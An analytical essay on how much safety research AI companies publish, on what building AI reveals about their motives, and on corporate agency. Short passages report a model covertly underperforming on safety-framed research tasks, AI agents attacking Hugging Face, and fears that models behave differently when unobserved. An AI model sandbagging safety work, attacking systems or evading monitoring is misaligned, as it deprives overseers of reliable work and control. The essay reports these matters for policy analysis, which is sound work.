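Anyone can count a company's publications without the company's help. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from an index that Google DeepMind began in 2023. Google's Gemini model estimated from the titles alone how likely each publication was to be about safety, capability or something else. The post then classifies each publication as safety or not, and fits a curve to show how each company's safety share changed.

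The results go against the companies' reputations. Safety's share of Anthropic's research fell steadily, while OpenAI's share rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. According to the post, Anthropic owes its reputation as "the safety company" mostly to its work around 2023, and people judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

That conclusion is too strong. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate website for its alignment team, which the count seems to have missed. If researchers moved their work to that site over time, Anthropic's share would appear to fall even if they were doing as much as before. The post itself suggests that the share may instead have fallen because the teams behind products such as Claude Code started to publish more. Anthropic also averaged only about 17 posts a year, so chance alone could easily move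 a year's share by 20 percentage points. Google DeepMind's share is low because it publishes a great deal of scientific research that has little to do with chatbots or agents.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. It classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, with the help of OpenAI's o3-mini model. By its count, these made up about 15% of the companies' papers and about 12% of the universities'.

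However, we can learn little about OpenAI or Anthropic from the 15%, because they produced few of the papers. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By that count, OpenAI had 64 of the five companies' 1,527 papers and Anthropic had 62, while Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had the other 92%.

Strauss and colleagues care more about which kinds of safety the companies study. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or errors that could make a company liable. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have a financial reason to avoid this research, because its findings could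 hurt sales or help people who are suing them. The flattering version of ChatGPT, released a month after their sample ended, caused the kind of harm that they say companies neglect.

But a company can study how people use its products without writing papers about it. OpenAI's A/B test of that version of ChatGPT was research of this kind, and it influenced the decision to release without appearing in a journal.

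In an earlier survey, from 2024, Oscar Delaney and two colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked only for gaps in the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, sorted them into nine approaches, and considered whether each approach would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Three approaches had few or no papers, and companies had little incentive to pursue them: deliberately training models to have bad aims so that researchers can study them, making groups of AI systems safe together, and designing systems to be safe from the start. Anthropic has since published more research of the first kind, so a company may fill a gap even when the commercial reasons to do so are weak.

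### Reading values from papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, is an attempt to infer what researchers value from the text of their papers. The team chose 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They read the parts where authors explain and justify their work and labelled each sentence with the values it expressed, such as performance, efficiency or novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Authors with ties to large technology companies were much more common in the later papers.

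The study shows clearly what machine-learning researchers thought they should put in a paper, but it is much weaker evidence of what they cared about. A researcher who worries about harm may leave it out of a paper on faster training because reviewers don't expect to find it there. In 2020 one of the two conferences, NeurIPS, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and many more papers then did so, although not all of their authors had become more concerned about harm in that year.

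Birhane and her colleagues also selected papers that other researchers had cited often, so their sample reflects readers' tastes as well as authors' choices. All the papers predate ChatGPT and many came from universities, so we cannot judge today's frontier developers from them.

### What the companies keep to themselves

A more basic problem with counting papers is that companies rarely publish the methods behind their most capable models, because rivals would copy them. Suppose a company completes 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and publishes papers on 60 of the safety projects and 90 of the capability projects. Safety then makes up 10% of its projects but 40% of its papers. If the company starts publishing less of its capability research, the safety share of its papers will rise even though the research itself hasn't changed.

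Companies also withhold some safety research, which makes safety's share of their research look smaller. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects what current and former staff have said about this. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, and that most of their work "isn't published". Leo Gao, who still worked there, said that OpenAI published most of its research on extinction risk. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to that risk. Another former employee said it was much harder to publish a policy problem without a solution.

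Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to a Financial Times report that the essay summarises. Former staff said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than rival models. Two researchers at Anthropic described more freedom, but said that teams weigh the value of publishing against the work it takes.

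Some of this secrecy is harmless or even responsible. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a description of how to get around a model's safeguards could help criminals. The essay argues that ordinary reasons like these probably explain most unpublished safety work. It also describes less attractive motives, such as wanting to be known as the only safe company, or hiding a safety method that would be too expensive to use. It compares this to the self-driving car industry, where people told researchers that they treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

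If findings about unsolved problems are harder to publish, the published safety papers will be more reassuring than the research as a whole. This bias is a bigger concern than the missing papers themselves, because outsiders use published findings to judge how dangerous the models are.

### What share would a safety-minded company choose?

Critics who call 6% too low need some idea of what would be enough. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan uses a model to address the question.

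Gan's race model, described earlier, kept safety research at 5% of all compute. Here Gan lets that share vary for a single company under a regulator. The company starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed.

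In the model, the value customers get rises with the square root of the compute that serves them, so the last few chips matter less to them than the first. If capability research keeps its 50% and customers can lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the dangerous period, then:

customer share = 45% × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2%

This leaves 14.8% for safety research, nearly three times the original share. Gan assumes that safety researchers would learn half of what they currently learn even without compute of their own, for example by studying models already in use. The other half depends on compute, with diminishing returns:

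speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Gan works out the case of 11.5%. The same two formulas give the other rows of the table.

| Value that customers give up | Safety's share of all compute | Speed of learning, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 9.4% | 1.19 |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 1.36 |
| 20% | 21.2% | 1.53 |

In the model, the correct share therefore depends on how much the regulator, or a company acting on its own, is willing to give up. That willingness is one of the three parts of a safety attitude.

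Gan also finds that a company should usually spend more on safety at the beginning, relative to spending on customers, because safety knowledge gained early protects it against every later danger. An 11.5% sacrifice timed this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. The advice can change if safety research quickly becomes more productive as models improve. Amodei used this kind of reasoning to argue against slowing down in 2023.

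Gan also asks whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will eventually free up. If those chips can serve customers as soon as the dangerous period ends, customers lose a lot by waiting, so the compute should come from them; otherwise it should come from capability research.

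The company should also take compute from capability research if that research uses more than about 64% of the total, because losing one percentage point from such a large share causes little delay. Gan thinks Anthropic may be in this position, since its accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. But not all of that is capability research, and another of Gan's estimates would put the minimum at 62%. The model leaves out prices and assumes that the company has no aims of its own, so it doesn't show what a company with investors would want to do.

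To compare Gan's shares with Anthropic's 6%, we have to calculate them as shares of research compute alone. This raises Gan's starting point to about 9% and the 14.8% to about 23%. Anthropic's 6% is below both, although some of the difference must come from its narrow definition.

The 23% depends on guesses about how much safety research achieves, so it is not a standard that a company has failed to meet. Gan chose the speed of learning to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which Gan interprets as meaning that a year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a related paper on limiting risk, describes the productivity of safety research as a number "that nobody knows".

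When AI does the research, the same amount of compute can also achieve less on safety than on capabilities. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capability research.

Two companies that fear a catastrophe equally could therefore choose very different safety shares. If all safety learning depended on compute, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% would speed up that learning by 72% in Gan's model. If only a tenth depended on compute, the same increase would speed it up by 7%, and the company might do more good by hiring researchers or releasing its next model later.

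## If a company believes AI is dangerous, what does building it reveal?

A company that fears a catastrophe could also decide not to build the next model. In November 2026 a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders criticised Anthropic for building anyway. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Many people go further and conclude that such a company can't believe its own warnings.

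This argument uses revealed preference, the method of inferring preferences from choices. Economists developed it to study shoppers, and it works much less well for AI companies.

### What a shopper's choices reveal

Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938 because he wanted a theory of consumers that did not rely on guesses about their feelings. Suppose a loaf costs $2 and an apple costs $1, and a shopper spends $12 on four loaves and four apples. The shopper could have bought two loaves and six apples for $10 but didn't, so the choice reveals a preference for the first basket.

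Samuelson added a consistency test, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. A shopper who picks the first basket when they can afford the second must never pick the second when they can afford the first. If the price of a loaf falls to $1 and the price of an apple rises to $2, the first basket costs $12 and the second costs $14. A shopper who now buys the second basket fails the test, and an economist can no longer say which basket the shopper prefers.

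The economist Amartya Sen objected that people's choices depend on more than their preferences. In one of his examples, a guest who would like an apple politely leaves the last one in the bowl, but would take one if there were two. Someone who saw only the guest leaving the last apple might wrongly conclude that the guest doesn't like apples.

Sen also discussed the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted selfishly than if both did. Their behaviour therefore doesn't reveal which joint outcome they prefer. AI companies can be in a similar position. In the earlier example, both firms went fast, although each would have been better off if both had been careful.

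The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that people's choices come from their preferences and beliefs together, so we can't work out what they prefer without knowing what they believe. In his example, Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. To interpret an AI company's decision to build, we would need to know what it thought would happen if it stopped, and what else it thought it could do.

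### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The problem is worse if we also don't know how well the agent reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They described an agent using three mathematical objects:

- A *reward function*, R, gives every action in every situation a score from −1 to 1, depending on how much the agent wants it.
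- A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into behaviour. It contains the agent's skill at reasoning, its biases and its mistakes.
- A *policy*, π, lists what the agent would do in every situation.

The planner acts on the reward function to produce the policy:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the agent's policy π and wants to find its planner p and reward function R. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to make 12, when they could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some possible planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assumed that the observer knew the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, which is more than anyone knows about an AI company.

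Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They showed that this doesn't solve the problem:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself.
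2. Some absurd pairs are almost that simple. In one, the agent wants nothing at all and just happens to behave this way. In another, its only wish in each situation is to do exactly what it does.
3. If we reverse both the correct reward function and the correct planner, we get an agent that wants the opposite and always fails to get it. It behaves in exactly the same way, and its description is about as short.
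4. The correct pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the agent's real biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this point but did not prove it.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct answer is the shortest. But in any ordinary language, we can't use simplicity to tell even whether an agent wants something or its opposite.

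### One company, three explanations

Suppose a company releases ten models, one after another, and each adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, raising it from 15% to 18% in total. At least three explanations fit the company's behavior.

| The company is | What it wants | Why it releases all ten models |
|---|---|---|
| A competent profit-seeker | Money | It knows about the risk, but the models earn a lot |
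| A safety-seeker with mistaken beliefs | The lowest possible risk | It thinks the ten models will lower the risk from 15% to 12% |
| A safety-seeker that plans badly | The lowest possible risk | It ignores any risk below half a percentage point and never adds up the ten decisions |

We can't tell from the releases which explanation is right. They would also fit a company that wanted to lose money and got every decision wrong. We rule that out because we assume, before looking at the evidence, that a company is unlikely to fail so consistently. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about one another's motives.

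Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that anyone who infers a motive from behaviour has to assume something about how the agent thinks, not that motives are unknowable. They give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he is playing with great confidence, and Alice stays in. She may want Bob's money and be judging his hand by the odds, which suggest she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging his hand by his confidence, which suggests she will lose. We could find out which by looking at how she reaches her decision, or by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

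The equivalent for a company would be to read its internal documents, assuming they record what its managers really thought. We could also watch what it does when circumstances change, assuming its aims stay the same. The profit-seeker should stop releasing models when they no longer make money. The mistaken safety-seeker should stop when it learns that its models increase the risk, and the bad planner should stop when someone adds up the ten decisions. If a company carries on after clear warnings, the two more charitable explanations, mistake and bad planning, become less likely, assuming a company that cares about safety would listen.

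The more likely safety-minded companies are to believe that building powerful AI makes the world safer, the less we learn about a company's attitude to safety from its decision to build. Suppose a company is equally likely to be safety-minded or indifferent. A safety-minded company has a 95% chance of building if it thinks this makes the world safer and a 5% chance if it doesn't, while an indifferent company has a 95% chance either way. If 90% of safety-minded companies think building helps, 86% of them will build, and seeing a company build lowers the probability that it is safety-minded from 50% to 48%. If only 10% think so, 14% will build, and the probability falls to 13%.

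### "If they believed it, they would stop"

A company that warns about AI and still builds it may not believe the warnings. It may also believe them but give the harm little weight, or its own interests may have led it to convince itself that building AI is right. Or it may think that if it stopped, someone worse would take the lead.

Insincerity does not explain Amodei's behaviour well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) relays a report by The Information based on interviews with investors, employees and others. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team at OpenAI worried that the model might be AGI, which delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. In 2026 a director suggested that Anthropic improve its image by advertising the good AI could do, such as discovering drugs. Amodei refused because he thought the technology raised more existential questions. One investor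 described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

Amodei doesn't always take the chance to frighten people. In September the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and he changed the subject, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Nate Soares, who writes as So8res and has long argued against building superintelligent AI, offers this as an example of Anthropic's evasiveness, but it also counts against the theory that Amodei uses fear of extinction to sell his product.

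The case against OpenAI is stronger. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, points to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his complaint that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. We would expect a company that wanted rules for everyone to support audits. But OpenAI later backed audits in California, and it might have objected to the details of the other bills.

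A company may instead believe the warnings and accept the risk because it wants the benefits. Profit is one of them, but Amodei also writes about people who will die if AI arrives late. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent 40 million of those deaths, the number lost to a year's delay would equal 0.5% of the world's population. By this count, a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the danger, so the benefits to patients don't give him a good reason to hurry. They would be a better reason for someone who thought a delay would hardly reduce the risk.

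Self-serving belief is harder to rule out, because people who hold such beliefs are sincere. Fortune (2026) observes that what Amodei thinks humanity needs also suits Anthropic's brand, though it does not accuse him of insincerity. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeatedly mentions the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, which also distinguishes Claude from its competitors.

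Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and quit in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how a belief can become more convenient over time. He thinks the founders were sincere, but that people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

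### Why a worried company might build

Amodei's main reason for building AI is that others would build it anyway. He thinks that if companies like Anthropic don't, they leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He also writes that AI companies themselves are the next level of risk, which is awkward for his own position. The US government has a similar fear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

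Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a company doesn't build AI and 15% if it does. A company that cares only about preventing catastrophe would then have good reason to build, because building lowers the risk by five percentage points. This holds even if the company believes its own product has a serious chance of killing everyone.

The two percentages might come from the following estimates. If the company stays out, a careless rival will lead and the risk will be 20%. If it joins, it has a 50% chance of leading and reducing the risk to 10%. Otherwise the risk stays at 20%, so the overall risk from joining is 15%.

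This leaves out how the company affects its rivals, which could make the result better or worse:

risk with the company = chance it leads × risk if it leads + chance a rival leads × risk if a rival leads + extra risk from a faster race

| What the company does to its rivals | Risk if a rival leads | Extra risk from a faster race | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0 | 15% |
| Makes them more careful | 16% | 0 | 13% |
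| Makes them more careful but also faster | 16% | 8 points | 21% |

Amodei and his critics disagree largely about these two effects. Amodei bases his case on making rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company also accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy.

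Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei says in a footnote that a company in second place can still improve its rivals' practices to some extent, though less effectively than the leader can.

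So it matters how much of a lead the company needs. After the White House accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the remark in a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this one better.

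Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's chip-design team, $500 billion of compute deals, and heavy spending on accelerating AI research. Amodei replied that much of what Calvin criticised follows from a strategy the company has held for years. That is a fair answer to the charge that these actions contradict Anthropic's stated beliefs. But a company interested only in money would do the same things, so they don't support his account of Anthropic's motives.

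The example with 20% and 15% also includes only two options. A company could build more slowly, concentrate on safety research, or put most of its political effort into stopping the race. If one of those would lower the risk to 10%, choosing 15% over 20% is a poor defence. Soares says he isn't sure whether it is right to build superintelligence more safely than the competition, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*". Sen's and Hausman's objections therefore also apply to the defence. If a company builds because it thinks this is better than not existing, its choice doesn't reveal how it would compare building with a serious campaign to slow everyone down.

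### Are the numbers true, or just convenient?

The people who estimate that their company reduces the risk from 20% to 15% often own shares in it, which gives them a financial reason to believe it. The estimate may still be correct. Nobody can check it directly, but there are some indirect signs of whether it is.

One way to distinguish honest from self-serving belief is to look at how a company's views change. New evidence should sometimes make an honest observer more favourable to the company's plans and sometimes less. If a company revised its view six times, and each revision was independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six supporting faster growth would be 1 in 64. Zarkesh describes only two changes at Anthropic, from doubting whether to do capability research to staying near the frontier, and then to pushing it forward. On the same assumptions, the chance of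 both going that way would be 1 in 4. His account fits self-serving belief, but two changes alone are weak evidence for it.

In September, Amodei did call for a slowdown, but he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company could hold that view without giving up much. An estimate implying that Anthropic should slow down *alone* would be much less convenient, and therefore better evidence of independent judgment.

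Rivals have made the same argument for themselves. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with powerful AI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023 and said he didn't trust OpenAI or Google. Each founder may have thought a more responsible competitor would make the world safer, but they can't all have been the most responsible. The result was more companies racing, which tends to increase the danger in the economists' models. Anthropic could still be right about itself. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical essay by CA23 (2026) on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic's models are better behaved than OpenAI's and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

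The claim that somebody else would build the technology can also be checked against the industry's history. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up its language models quickly so that it would have time to make them safe before anyone else caught up. But she found that other companies and investors did not put huge sums into scaling until ChatGPT became a success. Even Google, which had invented the underlying design, didn't treat chatbots as urgent. If Hao is right, OpenAI's researchers underestimated how much they were accelerating the race.

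The claim is much more credible now. In 2026 several American companies are at or near the frontier, and Chinese developers are some months behind. If one company stopped today, the others would almost certainly continue, though perhaps not quite as fast.

People may keep building a dangerous technology after their stated reason for building it no longer applies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, comparing the AI race to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they thought Germany might build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere close to building one. Joseph Rotblat then left the project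 on grounds of conscience, but nearly everyone else stayed.

A similar test applies to the fear of China. Anthropic says that democracies "currently hold a substantial lead in compute". If China is the main reason to move fast, a company should be more willing to slow down when that lead is large. Amodei does argue that America has room for some caution. But Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, and the US government could restrain all three. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with little setup time. A company that cites China but is really worried about its American rivals should welcome such a requirement.

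Finally, a company can say in advance what would change its mind. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a serious promise, but he doesn't say what evidence would be enough. He has put the chance that AI goes "very, very badly" at 25%, and Anthropic has not stopped. His promise also concerns whether anyone can build AI safely, while the example depends on whether *Anthropic* makes the world safer. Anthropic could conclude that it doesn't, and the promise still wouldn't require it to stop if it believed that someone could build AI safely.

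Measuring Anthropic's lead over its rivals would be useful. CA23 thinks Anthropic's "revealed strategy" is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause and use up its lead on safety research, and then use more powerful AI for some decisive act that ends the danger. This is another inference from behaviour, with all the problems that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. But if it is correct, the plan depends on a large enough lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month. Anthropic could respond by publishing how large a lead it thinks it needs, and what it would do if its lead were smaller.

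### The argument in autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and said outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them.

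Pachocki's argument starts from how developers make AI. They repeat a simple training step an enormous number of times, and get a system so complex that nobody fully understands it. They can reward good behaviour in training, but the model will later face situations that training did not cover. He worries most about whether it will still hold human values in those situations, especially if it thinks nobody is watching. He says no satisfactory theory can predict this, so researchers have to rely on tests and monitoring, and monitoring is getting harder.

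The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls this an odd warning from Pachocki, who leads research at the company releasing models fastest. The timing of Astra's release doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI is insincere, because his warning is mainly about training stronger models, not releasing ones that already exist. Pachocki also says that Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it, so replacing the old one might have made users safer.

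But a better-behaved model can still be more dangerous. If Astra misbehaved half as often but could do four times as much damage each time, the expected harm would double. Pachocki says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", and The Next Web reports that the company spends an extra 20% of compute on safety monitoring. That is a real expense, although an indifferent company might also pay it to avoid another incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Pachocki's promise would be easier to judge if OpenAI said what level of danger would make it stop.

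Pachocki gives a competitive reason for working toward self-improving AI, so OpenAI is in the prisoner's dilemma that Sen described. Its behaviour therefore can't show which outcome Pachocki would choose for the whole industry.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that he had changed his mind about the pace of AI progress because AI had begun to accelerate its own development around the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could hijack computers to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to limit the rate of progress together, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only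 to admitting the evaluators.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic should slow down immediately if Amodei expects such danger within a year. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His best reply to the objection is that a slowdown by Anthropic alone would leave the lead to companies he trusts less. This reply is consistent, but it relies on the same convenient estimate of Anthropic's influence.

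Five days later, Karpf argued that Amodei, unlike Altman or Musk, believes what he says, but is "not worried enough to delay going public". This assumes that a more worried person would have delayed. If Amodei thinks that raising money keeps Anthropic ahead, and that its lead makes the world safer, his worry is a reason to go public sooner.

Karpf could reply that the sale also made a slowdown harder. It brought in shareholders who had paid for rapid growth, and whose money Anthropic may need again, at a time when Amodei thought the industry might need to slow down within months. Suppose 50% of executives who give the danger great weight would make such a sale, compared with 90% of those who give it little weight. The sale would then lower the probability that Amodei gives it great weight from 50% to 36%, which is only moderate support for Karpf's view.

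Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make rivals do the testing Anthropic already does. But any company that does what it thinks is right will benefit from a rule that makes its competitors do the same. Proposals that would work against Anthropic's interests are more informative. In November Amodei called for a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, although Anthropic's business plan depends heavily on automating research. He also opposed any weakening of the law that makes companies pay for harm they cause. The speed limit would bind Anthropic's rivals too, so calling for it is still weaker evidence than slowing down unilaterally would be.

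Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because of his concerns about safety and now runs the AI Futures Project, made a different criticism. He told Mills for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that he doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely, and that people who work on scaling "are doing something wrong". He thinks the leading companies should stop using their vast compute to improve models. His criticism doesn't depend on anyone lying. OpenAI employees have invited him back to speak, and he describes companies full of people who keep asking whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys".

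The best reply to Kokotajlo is again that one company's withdrawal might make things worse. If the risk would be 20% without a careful company and 15% with it, its withdrawal would leave everyone else in more danger. Kokotajlo's best answer is that the 20% may be too high, because a company that stopped would no longer push its rivals to go faster and would give governments a dramatic reason to act. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, suggests that it may be good to start with American regulation, before any international agreement. Amodei now wants legislation too, so he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what a company should do until it passes. The answer depends on how rivals would respond if a leading company stopped capability research, and no frontier developer has stopped for long enough to find out.

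## Can a company have a motive at all?

Amodei can explain why he builds AI, and an observer can ask whether he means it. It is less clear what it would mean for Anthropic to have a reason. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, who disagree about how dangerous their work is, and its directors, investors and executives want different things from it. Yet people say OpenAI wants to win, or doesn't care about safety, as if it were one person.

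Philosophers disagree about whether a company can literally have a motive. If it can, the best evidence of that motive may be in the company's rules and procedures. If only people can have motives, an observer has to find out who made each decision and why.

### Intentions in a decision structure

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies can have intentions. He argued that a company has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who may decide what and rules for recognising when a decision belongs to the company. Under such a rule, for example, a merger might count as the company's decision only if the board approves it and it fits company policy.

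In French's example, executives at Gulf Oil vote to join a cartel of uranium producers. Each may have a private reason, and one may have taken a bribe. French says the company still has its own reason for joining, which we can find in the policies behind the vote.

A company's reasons can outlast the people who act on them. Suppose an AI developer's policy allows the release of any model that scores below a certain level on a test of hacking ability. The manager who approves a release may think the policy is reckless, and her successor may never have thought about it, but both approve models because the policy permits it. We can explain both releases without knowing what either manager thought of the policy.

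But a company's official structure often differs from how people there actually make decisions. When OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman, French's account implies that OpenAI intended to dismiss him. Yet pressure from employees and investors soon reversed the decision. French could reply that OpenAI's real decision structure gave employees and investors a veto. But if we can discover that structure only by seeing who wins, it doesn't help us much to work out what a company intends.

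### Three directors and a dangerous model

In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that a group can be a rational agent if it can mimic the way individual agents act. Roughly, it has to form beliefs, have aims, and act on them consistently, but it doesn't have to be conscious. They also argue that such a group's beliefs can differ from those of most of its members.

Three directors of an AI company must decide whether to delay a model. They all accept the rule that they should delay it if it is dangerous *and* a delay would help, and otherwise release it.

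| | Is the model dangerous? | Would a delay help? | Should we delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The board votes only on the last question and releases the model. Two of the three directors think the model is dangerous, and two think a delay would help. All three would vote to delay a model if they thought it was dangerous and that a delay would help. An outsider would therefore be wrong to infer from the release that the board thought the model was safe, thought a delay would be pointless, or didn't care.

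Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the board instead votes on the first two questions and applies the rule to settle the third, it delays the model even though two directors oppose a delay. The same directors with the same beliefs can therefore release a model or hold it back, depending on which questions the chair puts to a vote.

The pattern isn't especially rare. If each director answered the first two questions by tossing a coin, it would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of the time. The figure approaches 25% as the board grows. Real directors hear the same evidence and discuss it, so these figures don't measure how often it happens in practice.

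A board can't escape the dilemma just by finding a cleverer way to count votes. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

- It accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each question only by the votes on that question, using the same rule every time.
- It always gives the group complete and consistent answers.

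A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of the other conditions. It might let its earlier decisions settle a later question. Suppose the directors resolve in March that the model is dangerous and in April that a delay would help. In May they must either delay the model against the wishes of two directors or contradict what they have told regulators. If they delay it, the board holds the view that the company should delay, although most of the directors reject it. This is a good reason to treat some organisations as agents in their own right.

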